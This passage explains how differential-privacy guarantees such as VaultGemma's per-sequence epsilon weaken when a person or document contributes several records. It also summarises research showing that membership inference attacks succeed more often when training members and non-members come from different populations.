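Even with random batches, μ grows about k-fold for a person with k records. The records rarely land in the same batch, so about k times as many batches contain one of them. In the central-limit formula for DP-SGD, this is like multiplying the sampling rate by k. In the earlier run with 10,000 steps, μ is 1.31 for a person with one record and about 3.9 for a person with three, and the highest possible AUC rises from 0.82 to 0.997.

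If the batches are fixed in advance and the person's records are in different ones, μ grows by a factor of only √k. In this case the attacker already knows which steps to look at, so extra records don't make those steps easier to find.

The unit of protection matters for VaultGemma because its guarantee covers a single sequence, and its training data could repeat a document. For a single sequence, epsilon is 2 and delta is about 1 in 10 billion. For a one-sequence document with seven copies, the group privacy formula gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 1 in 50,000. The real leakage may be much lower, but the published guarantee doesn't rule out a successful attack on such a document.

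A developer can avoid multiplying epsilon by a person's number of records by applying the privacy guarantee to each person instead of each record. The training program then samples people, groups each person's records, and clips their combined contribution to each training step. This requires knowing which records belong to whom, which is easy for data from phones but often impossible for text from the web.

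### Records that resemble each other

Records from different people can also be related, for instance because all the patients in a dataset come from one hospital. In the final version of their paper on the advantage limit, *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries and colleagues tested attacks on data where members and non-members came from different groups. They used ordinary attacks, such as flagging records on which the model had low error, that did not deliberately use the differences between groups.

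In the most extreme test, Humphries and colleagues used a clustering program to divide US census records into two groups with different characteristics. They trained the model on the records of 10,000 people from one group and took the non-members from the other. At an ε of 1 or more, the attacks had an advantage close to 1, although the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. The attacks did much worse when the researchers mixed the two groups and divided them at random.

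More natural differences also helped the attacker:

- Four hospitals had collected data on heart disease. The attack was much more accurate when the members came from one hospital and the non-members from the other three than when the team mixed all the patients.
- For hospital stays in Texas, with members from one health region and non-members from the rest, the increase was smaller.
- Two research groups had each prepared a dataset from US census records. With members from one and non-members from the other, the attacks did considerably better than on mixed data, and DP-SGD hardly helped.

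Humphries and colleagues stress that these results don't contradict differential privacy. DP-SGD limits the effect of each record, but the model can still learn what thousands of similar records have in common. In the worst case, all n training records are identical, and together they can change the attacker's odds by a factor of up to e^(nε).

Arguably, not all of this is membership inference. In another test, the model predicted people's incomes. The share of men in the training data varied, while the non-members were half men and half women. With only women in the training data and an epsilon of 0.01, the attack did about as well as against a model trained without noise on balanced data. When most of the training records were men's, the attack could do worse than guessing, because women's incomes were easier to predict whether or not the women were members. The models were also about equally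 accurate on their training data and on new people from the same biased population, especially at low epsilons. The attack was therefore mostly detecting which kind of person the model predicted well.

An attacker who only recognises the group would also flag people from that group who weren't in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on 500 of its 50,000 patients, an attacker who recognised someone as a patient there would learn little about whether they were among the 500. But if it trained on all of them, recognising the group would be enough to identify who was in the training data, and a small epsilon for each record wouldn't prevent that.
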